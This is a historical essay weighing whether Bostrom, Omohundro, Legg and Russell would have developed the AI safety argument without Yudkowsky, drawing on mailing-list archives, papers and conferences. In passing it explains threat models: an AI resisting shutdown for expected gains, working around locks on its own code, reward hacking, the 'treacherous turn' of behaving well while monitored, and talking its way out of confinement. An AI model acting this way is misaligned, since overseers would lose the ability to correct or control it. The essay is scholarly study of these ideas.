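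This last concession weakens Yudkowsky's inference more than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that before he published anything there was an 80% chance that somebody would have assembled the argument if it was easy, and a 20% chance if it was hard. If nobody had done so, the odds that it was hard would be four times higher (0.8 ÷ 0.2). But once the essays were online, a person capable of assembling the argument would most likely have just read it there. A lack of independent versions would then be about as probable whether the argument was easy or hard, so it would be almost no evidence either way. Yudkowsky based his 2022 inference on the lack of independent versions in these later years.

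The defender also reported that Yudkowsky had kept some arguments to himself for years to see whether anybody else would produce them. This avoids part of the problem, because people could not have copied what he had not published. To judge the result, we would need a dated list of the arguments and some reason to think that anyone who found one would have published it. Someone might have found the same argument and kept quiet for the same reasons as Yudkowsky, or seen no need to write because he was known to be working on the subject. Others may have considered the same difficulties and decided that they were not lethal, and so would not have written a list of lethalities.

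Another participant pointed out that people could have reached the central insights of many fields, including Newton's and Darwin's, much earlier than they did. A long delay is evidence that few people are looking in the right place, but it doesn't mean that only the founders could make progress. Many more people may be able to contribute once somebody has shown them where to look.

### What was missing in 2000

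The separate ideas did not depend on Yudkowsky. Dated texts describe takeover by machines, badly chosen goals, self-improvement, the failure of confinement and the difficulty of switching a machine off, and all but a few of these texts appeared before he was born. We can be more confident of this than of almost anything else in the counterfactual, because we don't have to guess what anyone would have done.

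It is less certain that somebody else would soon have assembled these ideas into one argument. Good came close in 1970, but he spread the pieces over several papers and never explained why it would be hard to give a machine the right aim. Nobody had improved much on this by the time Yudkowsky began, which suggests that assembling the argument took unusual persistence. But the remaining steps were fairly short. Bostrom was worrying about the subject early, and in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a systematic case for instrumental convergence. If either of them would have written on the subject without Yudkowsky, then Yudkowsky brought the complete argument forward by perhaps a decade.

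Yudkowsky seems hardest to replace as someone who chose to work on the problem full-time. Good, Wiener and Vinge all had better credentials, and none of them did so. Any estimate of how rare such people were depends partly on when we start counting. The Institute was founded seven years after Vinge's essay, but thirty years after Good asked for an association. If people willing and able to start one had appeared on average once every ten years, the chance of none appearing in thirty years would have been e^(−3), or about 5%. Either such people were rarer than that, or hardly anyone could take the idea seriously until computers had improved. If weak computers were the obstacle, the chance of another founder would have kept rising after 2000, because computers kept improving regardless of Yudkowsky's writing.

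## Would Nick Bostrom have made the case without him?

Nick Bostrom is the person most likely to have assembled the argument for AI safety if Yudkowsky had not. He is a Swedish philosopher who founded a research institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which influenced the computer scientist Stuart Russell and alarmed the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He and Yudkowsky argued about superintelligence on the Extropians mailing list in December 1998, when Bostrom was 25 and at the London School of Economics and Yudkowsky was 19. The list's dated archive shows what each of them believed before the Singularity Institute existed.

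### "Exactly the wrong answer"

Yudkowsky still expected a superintelligence to discover what was objectively right, which he thought nobody yet knew. Paul Hughes, another member of the list, quoted him as saying he would defer to the superintelligence's opinion even if he knew that doing so would lead to our deaths.

In a thread titled *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Bostrom objected on 4 December 1998 that people already know some simple moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. (He explained a week later that he was not claiming that ethics contains objective truths.) He argued that if it also matters that people now alive survive the singularity, its timing matters. If postponing it by a year would greatly improve everyone's chances, he was fairly sure that waiting would be right.

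Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would have to accept any sound moral argument, so people could leave such questions to it. If superintelligences turned out not to care about morality, that would be a serious problem, but he saw no way to find out except by building one.

Bostrom then argued that a superintelligence might know right from wrong and still not want to do what is right. Some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He concluded that its designers should give it "strong moral drives", tied to a moral system that placed great value on human survival. This is a rough form of the orthogonality thesis with a proposed remedy, written two and a half years before Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*.

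Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the designers chose the wrong values, or if two values conflicted. A machine with a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to change even enough to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. Small errors in the original values might cancel out or grow as the machine improved itself. He gave built-in constraints a 1% chance of leading to paradise in a case where the alternative was extermination. People who enhanced their own intelligence would need the same constraints, and he thought this made success another hundred times less likely. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it particular ones. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure it was kind to people.

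The next day Bostrom (1998) proposed that people define a moral system that valued their survival and their gradual change into something more than human, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The machine would be clever enough to understand how they meant the system to apply in particular cases. He admitted that a mistake might be fatal, but thought that safeguards could make the outcome Yudkowsky feared less likely, such as letting democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws. He thought people should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because they want to survive.

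Bostrom understood that intelligence does not supply good motives, so somebody has to build them in, but he expected this to be manageable. Yudkowsky understood that a slightly wrong definition could produce a catastrophe, but he took this as a reason not to build in values at all. The later case for alignment research needs both points, that designers must choose a machine's goals and that choosing them well is very hard.

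Bostrom had tried to put off the question of how to control a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky had pressed him to discuss it at once. Bostrom answered that it was an interesting topic and that he hoped to write a paper on it over the Christmas holiday, but no such paper seems to have appeared.

### Does an AI need goals?

The argument resumed in February 1999 in a thread called *Posthuman mind control*. Billy Brown, another member of the list, worried that an AI would extend its moral rules in unintended ways. It might start from the rule that harming humans is wrong, decide that killing cows is equally wrong, and blow up McDonald's to save them. Bostrom replied on 25 February that designers could easily avoid this by making a superintelligence want to interpret its values as its creators had meant them. But the designers would still have to specify this desire correctly.

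Brown also expected the AI to improve its own goal system, and Bostrom asked by what standard it would judge the improvement. An agent can only evaluate new goals by its current ones, and a replacement will usually look worse by that standard. Researchers now count goal preservation among the main examples of instrumental convergence.

Yudkowsky took the opposite view on the same day. He thought he could write an AI with no initial goals, that superintelligences probably would not have goal systems, and that a completely constant goal system was a fantasy because choices change with intelligence. He considered goals "entirely unnecessary" and a peculiarity of human minds. Bostrom answered on 27 February that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so any system that behaves intelligently must have goals. He distinguished goals from emotions with the example of a cold, shrewd military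 commander, who may feel nothing but still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

Yudkowsky said that his fundamental value had changed from survival to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to doing what is right. Bostrom replied on 1 March that fundamental values can change, as they do at puberty, but not through a rational choice. He added that "do what is right" was almost empty as an instruction. When Yudkowsky cited someone who abandons New Age beliefs, Bostrom pointed out that believing in the healing power of crystals is a factual mistake, not a value.

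Bostrom was less far-sighted about containment. On 28 February Yudkowsky quoted him as saying that confinement, or close monitoring by a group of people, should be enough for AIs of about human level, and that only far more intelligent and malicious ones would be dangerous. Yudkowsky objected that the AI's goals would then have to stay intact as it grew beyond human intelligence, which he did not expect.

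These messages are the best evidence that Bostrom reached his ideas independently. He could not have learned from Yudkowsky that a superintelligence might lack good motives, or that it would tend to keep its goals, because Yudkowsky was arguing against both ideas. Yudkowsky did provoke him into stating them, but so did Brown, and the list had plenty of other people to argue with.

### Bostrom's work from 1997 to 2014

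Bostrom was already writing about the future before this exchange. In "Predictions from Philosophy?" (1997), he proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction. "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) defined superintelligence and argued that faster hardware and software modelled on the brain might produce it within a few decades. The paper dealt mainly with when superintelligence might arrive, not how to control it.

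In "Existential Risks" (2002), Bostrom gave a name to dangers that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Superintelligence was one of several he discussed. He also described a "good-story bias": people may underestimate the chance that humanity will go extinct suddenly, with no heroes and no struggle, because films rarely show it.

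Bostrom finally wrote about a superintelligence's motives in a six-page conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). His example was the paperclip maximiser, which would resist any attempt to change its goal. He thought everything might depend on a superintelligence's top goal, which should be friendliness. He argued that a friendly machine would stay friendly, because a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. He had used this argument against Brown in 1999 and now published it.

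The paper was short, and Bostrom himself called it a cartoonish sketch. At the end, he recommended building a superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. Few safety researchers would give this advice today, but Bostrom feared that people would use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, and thought a superintelligence could prevent this.

Bostrom also explored, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), how unguided evolution might produce complex, intelligent organisation while eliminating the forms of life that people value. He had raised a related worry on the mailing list in March 1999, when Yudkowsky asked who would be dumb enough to create AIs that wanted to survive and compete. Bostrom suspected that many people would, and that such a mindset could evolve even if nobody designed it. He returned to the idea in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, which has a section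 called "Evolution is not necessarily up".

In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Fitch's interview with him, *Letter from Utopia*, gives his background as physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy. These qualifications help explain how he got a university to house such an institute, and he gained them without Yudkowsky's help. He now had a salary and colleagues, but his institute covered many questions about humanity's future, and he could have given AI a much smaller share of its time.

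Yudkowsky may even have delayed Bostrom's treatment of AI. In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection for Oxford University Press, and Yudkowsky wrote its chapter on the risks of AI. Without him the editors would have needed another author, and Bostrom was an obvious choice. Bostrom's fullest statement on AI motives before his book *Superintelligence* came in 2012 with "The Superintelligent Will", in which he named the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. He reused the paper's title for chapter 7 of the book.

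### What Bostrom took from Yudkowsky

Two of the ten references in Bostrom's 2003 paper are to Yudkowsky. Bostrom cites *Creating Friendly AI* where he says that the top goal should be friendliness, and Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment where he says that a superintelligence might talk its way out of confinement. In that experiment Yudkowsky played a captive AI and tried to persuade another person, by typing, to let him out. Bostrom called the results preliminary evidence. Four years earlier he had been more confident that confinement would work, so Yudkowsky may have changed Bostrom's mind, although Vinge had already argued that confinement would fail.

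Yudkowsky is less prominent in *Superintelligence* than one might expect. Bostrom includes him among 60 people thanked for extensive discussions, but not among the 11 thanked for especially detailed comments. The bibliography lists nine of his works. According to the index, his name appears on 11 of about 260 pages of main text, six of them consecutive in chapter 13, and in some of the notes.

But counting names misses borrowed vocabulary. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a fairly simple AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself. His name appears in the main text of five chapters of Bostrom's book, while the index entries for "seed AI" cover eleven. Bostrom could have described the same idea in other words, and in his opening chapter he credits Good with perhaps being the first to state the essentials of an intelligence explosion. Still, the vocabulary suggests that Bostrom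 had been thinking about the subject alongside people who used Yudkowsky's terms.

Shared examples are harder to interpret. The book includes a "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", and Yudkowsky told a similar story in 2001. But others have credited the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, so Bostrom may not have taken it from Yudkowsky.

The largest idea that Bostrom clearly took from Yudkowsky is coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal that a machine should follow people's idealised wishes. Bostrom explains that the machine should act only where it can predict those wishes fairly confidently and where they broadly agree. He suggests that a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept the proposal, because each expects better-informed people to come round to his or her own view. He also goes through Yudkowsky's reasons for the proposal, including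 that it leaves room for moral progress and gives people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence.

Even here, Bostrom had an idea of his own to build on. In the 2003 paper, a year before Yudkowsky's proposal, he suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would judge the possible outcomes if we had thought about them for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. Bostrom also notes that moral philosophers had long discussed what an ideally informed and impartial observer would approve of. Without Yudkowsky, chapter 13 would probably have covered the same general approach, but with a less developed central example.

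The table gives an estimate for the whole book. The third column relies on the main text and index, and the last is conjecture.

| Chapters | Subject | Yudkowsky's visible part | Without him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 5 | History of AI, routes to superintelligence, advantages of being first | Not named in the main text | Much the same |
| 4, 6 | Speed of the change, powers of a superintelligence | A scale of intelligence and a scenario about DNA ordered by mail | Same argument, other examples |
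| 7 | Motives | An illustration about aliens in pulp magazines | Much the same |
| 8–10 | Catastrophic failures, methods of control, types of AI | Not named in the main text, but much common ground | Same outline, less detail |
| 11, 14, 15 | Worlds with many AIs, strategy, what to do | Not named in the main text | Mostly the same |
| 12 | How to give an AI values | Some of his early design ideas | Thinner |
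| 13 | Which values to give it | Coherent extrapolated volition | Substantially different |

Bostrom could have written chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* without Yudkowsky, because Bostrom had reached the chapter's main ideas by 1999 and Omohundro had published on instrumental convergence in 2008. In chapter 8, Bostrom combines these ideas with the claim that the first superintelligence might gain unstoppable power, and warns that human extinction is a plausible default outcome.

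It is harder to say why Bostrom came to think control would be difficult. In 1999 he thought designers could easily avoid unintended consequences, but by 2014 he thought the control problem looked quite difficult. Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* describes an AI told to make people smile, which paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Yudkowsky had made the same kind of objection in December 1998 with his example of immortal, screaming humans. Bostrom may have come to accept that objection, or he may have worked it out for himself between 1999 and 2014.

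He also gave up his earlier trust in monitoring. An AI with bad goals has good reason to behave well while people are watching, so that they will release it, and then to act on those goals once nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". The argument follows from instrumental convergence, so he could have found it on his own, but Yudkowsky's writing on confinement had given him a reason to look for it.

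### The joint chapter and Carl Shulman

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, for a Cambridge handbook. They point out that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its individual moves, only that they would tend towards a win. Similarly, people could not check everything a general AI might do, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he does not want people to die, and the two expect that most self-modifying minds would likewise keep their goals.

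Bostrom had defended that conclusion against Yudkowsky in 1999, so Yudkowsky was the one who had changed his mind on this point. He attributes the change to his work on optimisation, but he had heard Bostrom's argument first. The influence probably ran in both directions, so Bostrom would have lost less without Yudkowsky than a list of their shared ideas suggests.

The chapter closes with the harder problem of how a lasting mind's values should change. If the ancient Greek mathematician Archimedes had built such a mind with the fixed moral code of his time, it would have approved of slavery forever, and changing its values at random would not have helped. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's reasoning for coherent extrapolated volition, but the chapter doesn't record who wrote which part.

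Other people linked Bostrom to Yudkowsky's circle. Bostrom thanks Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked for the Singularity Institute, for both discussions and detailed comments. The index lists Shulman on three pages of the main text, in a part of chapter 11 about groups of copied minds that work together as one, and on several pages of notes. He and Bostrom also published a 2014 paper on selecting embryos for intelligence, a subject of chapter 2. Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, gave detailed comments as well.

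Shulman and Muehlhauser might have come to Oxford without Yudkowsky, but his Institute had employed them to work on AI risk when hardly anyone else would. Bostrom would still have had Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson and his Oxford colleagues, but he would have lost some of the readers best able to find mistakes in the chapters on control.

### Later, thinner or much the same?

Bostrom had the central worry before Yudkowsky did, had published it by 2003 and had an institute by 2005. Without Yudkowsky, he would almost certainly still have warned about superintelligence in print. Some of his warnings would have been nearly identical to the ones he published, because we can trace them to messages in which he disagreed with Yudkowsky.

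A book is a much larger commitment than a paper. Bostrom promised a paper on control, published a six-page sketch five years later, and published "The Superintelligent Will" nine years after that. During that time Yudkowsky and his Institute wrote long texts on the same problem, which gave Bostrom ideas to test and showed there was enough material for a book. Yudkowsky and others now describe *Superintelligence* as the original book-length introduction to the basics of alignment theory. Without Yudkowsky and his Institute, there would have been much less theory to introduce, and Bostrom might reasonably have spent those years on nanotechnology, human enhancement or existential risk in general.

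Bostrom might also have made the case sooner without Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky had not been available in 2008, Bostrom could have written the chapter on AI for his own collection, and the main argument of chapters 7 and 8 of *Superintelligence* would have appeared four years before "The Superintelligent Will". His delay may partly reflect a sensible division of labour with Yudkowsky.

Bostrom would probably have published the central argument between 2008 and the early 2010s, much as he did. A full book would probably have come a few years after 2014, and perhaps only once progress in AI had made the subject more pressing. It would have been strongest on motives, the routes to superintelligence and strategy, and weaker on how to give a machine good values. It would still have given readers a clear reason to be afraid, but fewer problems they could start working on.

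## Would Omohundro, Legg and Russell have raised the problem within computer science?

Bostrom's argument could alarm computer scientists, but many of them would have wanted it in their own technical terms. Steve Omohundro, Shane Legg and Stuart Russell had the training to restate it that way. Omohundro derived instrumental convergence from economics, Legg helped devise a formula for intelligence, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. All three eventually dealt with Yudkowsky's circle, so we need to know how much each had worked out beforehand.

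### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and had been a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois. By 2007 he ran Self-Aware Systems, a company in Palo Alto that was trying to build self-improving AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will appear in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His usual example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

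The argument applies to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system could choose to rewrite its own software. The robot has a strong reason to adopt a better algorithm, because it would help in every later game. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, doubted that designers could prevent this by locking the robot out of its own code. An intelligent machine would treat the lock as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden calculations.

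He then asked what such a system would turn itself into. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person would drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro called any such waste a vulnerability. Building on the decision theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern founded in the 1940s, he argued that an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as if it maximised expected utility. Maximising expected utility means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding up the results, and taking the action with the highest total.

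Animals don't reach this standard, because evolution corrects only the mistakes they get a chance to make. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. A self-improving AI could look for its own vulnerabilities in advance and remove them.

The more worrying drives follow from this. Suppose the robot's owner is about to switch it off, and it would otherwise win another 1,000 games. It wins none of them if it does nothing, but if it resists with a 5% chance of success, it can expect to win 50. So it resists, unless its designers have given it another goal that outweighs those 50 wins. It would also try to get more space, time, matter and energy. As Omohundro told the Summit, "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of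 these resources.

The robot would protect its goal too, for the reason Bostrom had given on the mailing list in 1999. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions and credited one to Carl Shulman, who later helped Bostrom with *Superintelligence*. An AI might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, because rivals who knew about the desire would be less likely to attack. Omohundro also warned designers against defining success as a number stored in the robot's memory, because the robot could then increase the number without playing any chess, which is a form of reward hacking.

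The argument from economics has a gap. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is rational if it values twitching. The theorem therefore does not prove that an advanced AI will pursue goals in the outside world. Omohundro assumed this when he gave his robot the goal of winning at chess. His argument is much stronger for systems that have such a goal than for AI in general.

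### How much did Omohundro owe to the Institute?

The earliest dated version of the argument is Omohundro's talk on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Institute's own Summit. He quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and said Yudkowsky had already brought it up. According to Omohundro's *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), about 1,000 people attended, and he was on the Institute's advisory board by 1 October. The Institute interviewed him that month. The published paper thanks Yudkowsky, Shulman and Legg, among others, for discussing its ideas.

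None of this proves that Yudkowsky gave Omohundro the idea. In StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, recorded around 2024, Omohundro recalled that he had thought AI an "unabashed good" for the first half of his forty years in the subject. He had begun to ask what would happen if it succeeded about twenty years earlier, he said. That puts his change of mind at about 2004, three years after Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* went online, though his round number could easily be off by a few years.

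The content of Omohundro's argument is better evidence that he reached it independently. Yudkowsky had come to his view by thinking about optimisation, whereas Omohundro used circular preferences, losing bets and the economics of scarce resources. Omohundro also hoped to build self-improving software at the company he ran, so he had a practical reason to ask how it would behave. And he did not need the Institute to find an audience, since he gave a talk on self-improving AI at Stanford's computer systems colloquium in October 2007.

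Omohundro would probably have written the paper without Yudkowsky, perhaps a little later and with fewer objections to answer. It is less likely that the paper would have started a field. *AI and the Future of Human Morality* (Omohundro 2008) describes a poll at the conference in Memphis where he had just presented the paper. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis asked an audience of about 130 scientists whether they should proceed at full speed even if general AI would probably cause human extinction. Omohundro was shocked when half of them raised their hands. These were the researchers most interested in general AI, and many of them already took the danger seriously enough to vote on it. A proof that chess robots misbehave would not have given them enough reason to change their plans.

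### Legg's formula and his fears

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also approached superintelligence through mathematics. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Marcus Hutter, treated intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and Hutter had turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

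Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, such as a simple game. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because there is no general way to find the shortest program.

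In the formula, the rewards come from the environments. An agent is intelligent if it is good at earning rewards, whatever they are for. Somebody who accepts this definition has no reason to expect intelligence to come with good motives, and is already close to the orthogonality thesis. Legg took the framework from AIXI, Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, and did not need Yudkowsky for any of it.

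Near the end of his thesis, Legg discussed what a superintelligent machine might do to the world. He thought it would come close to having absolute power, and that people should prepare while such a machine still seemed distant, because there would be too little time once it looked likely.

Legg expected such machines fairly soon. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed this view in about 2001, after Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades. The book explains Legg's timeline better than his fear of AI, because Kurzweil was an optimist. In 2011, Legg told LessWrong readers that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

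Legg had several chances to pick up that fear from Yudkowsky. Around 2000 he worked for Webmind, a New York company led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel, then Webmind's chief technology officer, endorsed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Yudkowsky's ideas were therefore known at or very near Legg's workplace, but this doesn't show that Legg read them at the time. He had certainly read them by September 2006, when he argued on his blog that nobody could prove a powerful AI would be friendly.

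*Machine Super Intelligence* (2009), the announcement of a talk Legg gave that October, reports that he received a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute after finishing his doctorate. The last topic it lists for the talk is whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. The prize came too late to have inspired his thesis, but it shows that Yudkowsky's allies were among the few people willing to reward such work.

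Without Yudkowsky, Legg would still have studied under Hutter and expected human-level AI within a few decades. He had also read and thought enough to notice that a machine good at achieving any goal might be dangerous. But he would have missed several years of argument with people who considered this the most important problem in the world. Without those arguments, he might have treated safety as something to deal with later, as most of his colleagues did.

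### Russell's question

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, raised the subject in print before Yudkowsky did. The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which he wrote with Peter Norvig, ends with a short discussion called "What if we do succeed?" Russell and Norvig recall a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World* in which someone asks a panel of quarrelling literary theorists what would follow if they were right. None of the theorists seems to have thought about it. They suggest that AI researchers might be just as confused if asked what would follow if they succeeded.

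In 1995 Yudkowsky was a teenager with no published work on AI, so he can't have influenced this passage. But the passage only raised a question. Thousands of students read the book in the next few years, and the question does not seem to have led any of them to found a research programme on the control of advanced AI.

Russell's best-known technical contribution to alignment also began as something else. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards and the machine learns how to earn them. Ng and Russell reversed the problem and asked what rewards would explain the behaviour of an expert. They assumed that the expert always chooses the best available action, so that

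Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s, a)

for every situation s and every alternative action a. Q is the total reward the expert can expect after taking an action and then behaving as usual, with later rewards counting for less.

Many different rewards satisfy this condition. If the reward is always zero, both sides are zero and the inequality holds for any behaviour. A driver who slows down near a school might be trying to protect children, avoid a fine or save fuel. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring rewards that make the expert's choices clearly better than the alternatives.

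Ng and Russell's "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000) suggested two uses for the method. Biologists could work out what a foraging bee is trying to achieve, and engineers could teach a machine to drive when nobody can write down exactly what good driving is. Neither use involves superintelligence. The method later became important to alignment because it offers a way for machines to learn what people want, but Ng and Russell were not led to that conclusion by the mathematics. Russell became an advocate of AI safety. Ng did not, and he remarked in 2015 that he worried about evil superintelligence no more than he worried about overpopulation on Mars.

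The textbook's third edition, published in late 2009, cites both Yudkowsky and Omohundro in a passage on the risks of AI. It cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while expecting their designs to contain mistakes. Either Russell or Norvig might have found these sources. It may have been Norvig, who had appeared on a panel with Omohundro in November 2008.

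In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell dates his first public attempt to explain the danger to November 2013, when he gave a talk to a mostly retired audience at Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He chose the arrival of superintelligent AI from five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, which included an asteroid that kills everyone and a visit from a superior alien civilisation. The talk came eight months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published, so the book may have strengthened Russell's concern but cannot have started it.

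Russell also told the magazine Quanta about a more personal turning point. While on sabbatical in Paris, he was taking the Métro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it struck him that the purpose of AI should be the quality of human experience. In the book he traces the problem of badly chosen goals to Wiener. He also argues, much as Omohundro did with his chess example, that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee when it is off.

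Russell doesn't describe Yudkowsky as the cause of his concern, and the dated record supports him. He had asked the question in 1995, had learned from his own research how hard it is to infer what people want, and by 2013 could see AI improving. But by then he had been reading Yudkowsky, among others, for several years. We can't tell whether he would have turned an occasional interest into a second career if nobody else had been working on the problem.

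MIRI's influence is easier to see in what Russell did next. He became an adviser to the institute, and in 2016 he opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which also supported MIRI. A professor of his standing could have found money for a laboratory elsewhere, but in 2016 it would have been much harder to find another funder willing to pay that much for research on controlling superhuman machines.

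In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body for AI researchers, gave Russell an award partly for "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety" (Robohub, *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In 2009, an AAAI panel had hoped to persuade the public that there was little to fear from AI.

### What the profession concluded by itself

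Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, convened that panel in 2008 as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Ng, Tom Mitchell, Tom Dietterich, the philosopher Margaret Boden, and Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 call for safeguards in software agents. Russell, Omohundro, Legg and Yudkowsky were not members.

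The panel is the closest we have to a test of what leading AI researchers would have done without Yudkowsky. Its members discussed the subject for several months by email and phone, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, acknowledged this precedent in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), but stressed that the biologists had faced fast and urgent developments, whereas some AI researchers found their own field's progress disappointingly slow.

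One of three subgroups considered the long-term dangers. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They wanted to tell the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists felt comfortable. The other two dealt with privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability, and machines that fake emotions.

The panel did agree that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could judge how likely one was. These suggestions might well have led to a research programme on the reliability of AI. But it would have dealt with unexpected behaviour in ordinary software, and a researcher who wanted to prevent human extinction would have struggled to get a grant from it.

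Yudkowsky was indirectly connected to the panel. AAAI set it up partly in response to public anxiety, to which the Institute's Summits had contributed. But the interim report mentions Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov, not Yudkowsky or the Institute. Kurzweil's bestseller and a century of science fiction would have been enough to prompt a similar panel.

The panel was calm mainly because it had a low opinion of current AI, and removing Yudkowsky would not have changed that opinion. The outsiders may also have made the panel less bold by putting the profession on the defensive. Selman gives this idea some support in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, where he recalled that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. But Kurzweil would still have been making his predictions without Yudkowsky.

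The profession's next step was also careful study without much alarm. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced Stanford's century-long programme of regular reports on AI back to the panel. Peter Stone, a member of the panel, chaired the first report in 2016, seven years after the panel. He and his colleagues found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

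### The Puerto Rico conference

Many researchers had become more worried by then. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit less than a year old, brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who worked on existential risk. It kept journalists out so that the researchers could speak freely.

The organisers published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. It did not mention extinction, and its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Almost any engineer could agree with this, and thousands of people signed, including Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich from the AAAI panel. Russell helped to draft an accompanying list of research priorities, which ranged from unemployment and legal liability to the control of machines more intelligent than people, and cited the AAAI panel as a forerunner.

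Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. Russell received one, and so did Dietterich and two other members of the AAAI panel, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. MIRI received $250,000. For the first time, computer scientists at ordinary universities could apply for money to work on AI safety without joining an organisation that most colleagues considered eccentric.

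According to Selman's slides, so many researchers were ready to listen mainly because machine perception had finally started to work after more than fifty years. Progress in AI seemed to be accelerating, and the old reassurance had become less convincing. On this evidence, improving technology did more than Yudkowsky to change researchers' minds.

But better technology alone would not have produced the Puerto Rico meeting. The physicist Max Tegmark led the effort, and his co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer whom Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded to take up the subject. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014. The meeting therefore depended on people who had learned about the danger from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, while the profession's own leaders were planning a hundred-year study.

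Selman, a respected computer scientist, even used Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" without mentioning him. He listed "Friendly AI by design" among the safeguards that researchers might agree on, and put Russell's name beside it.

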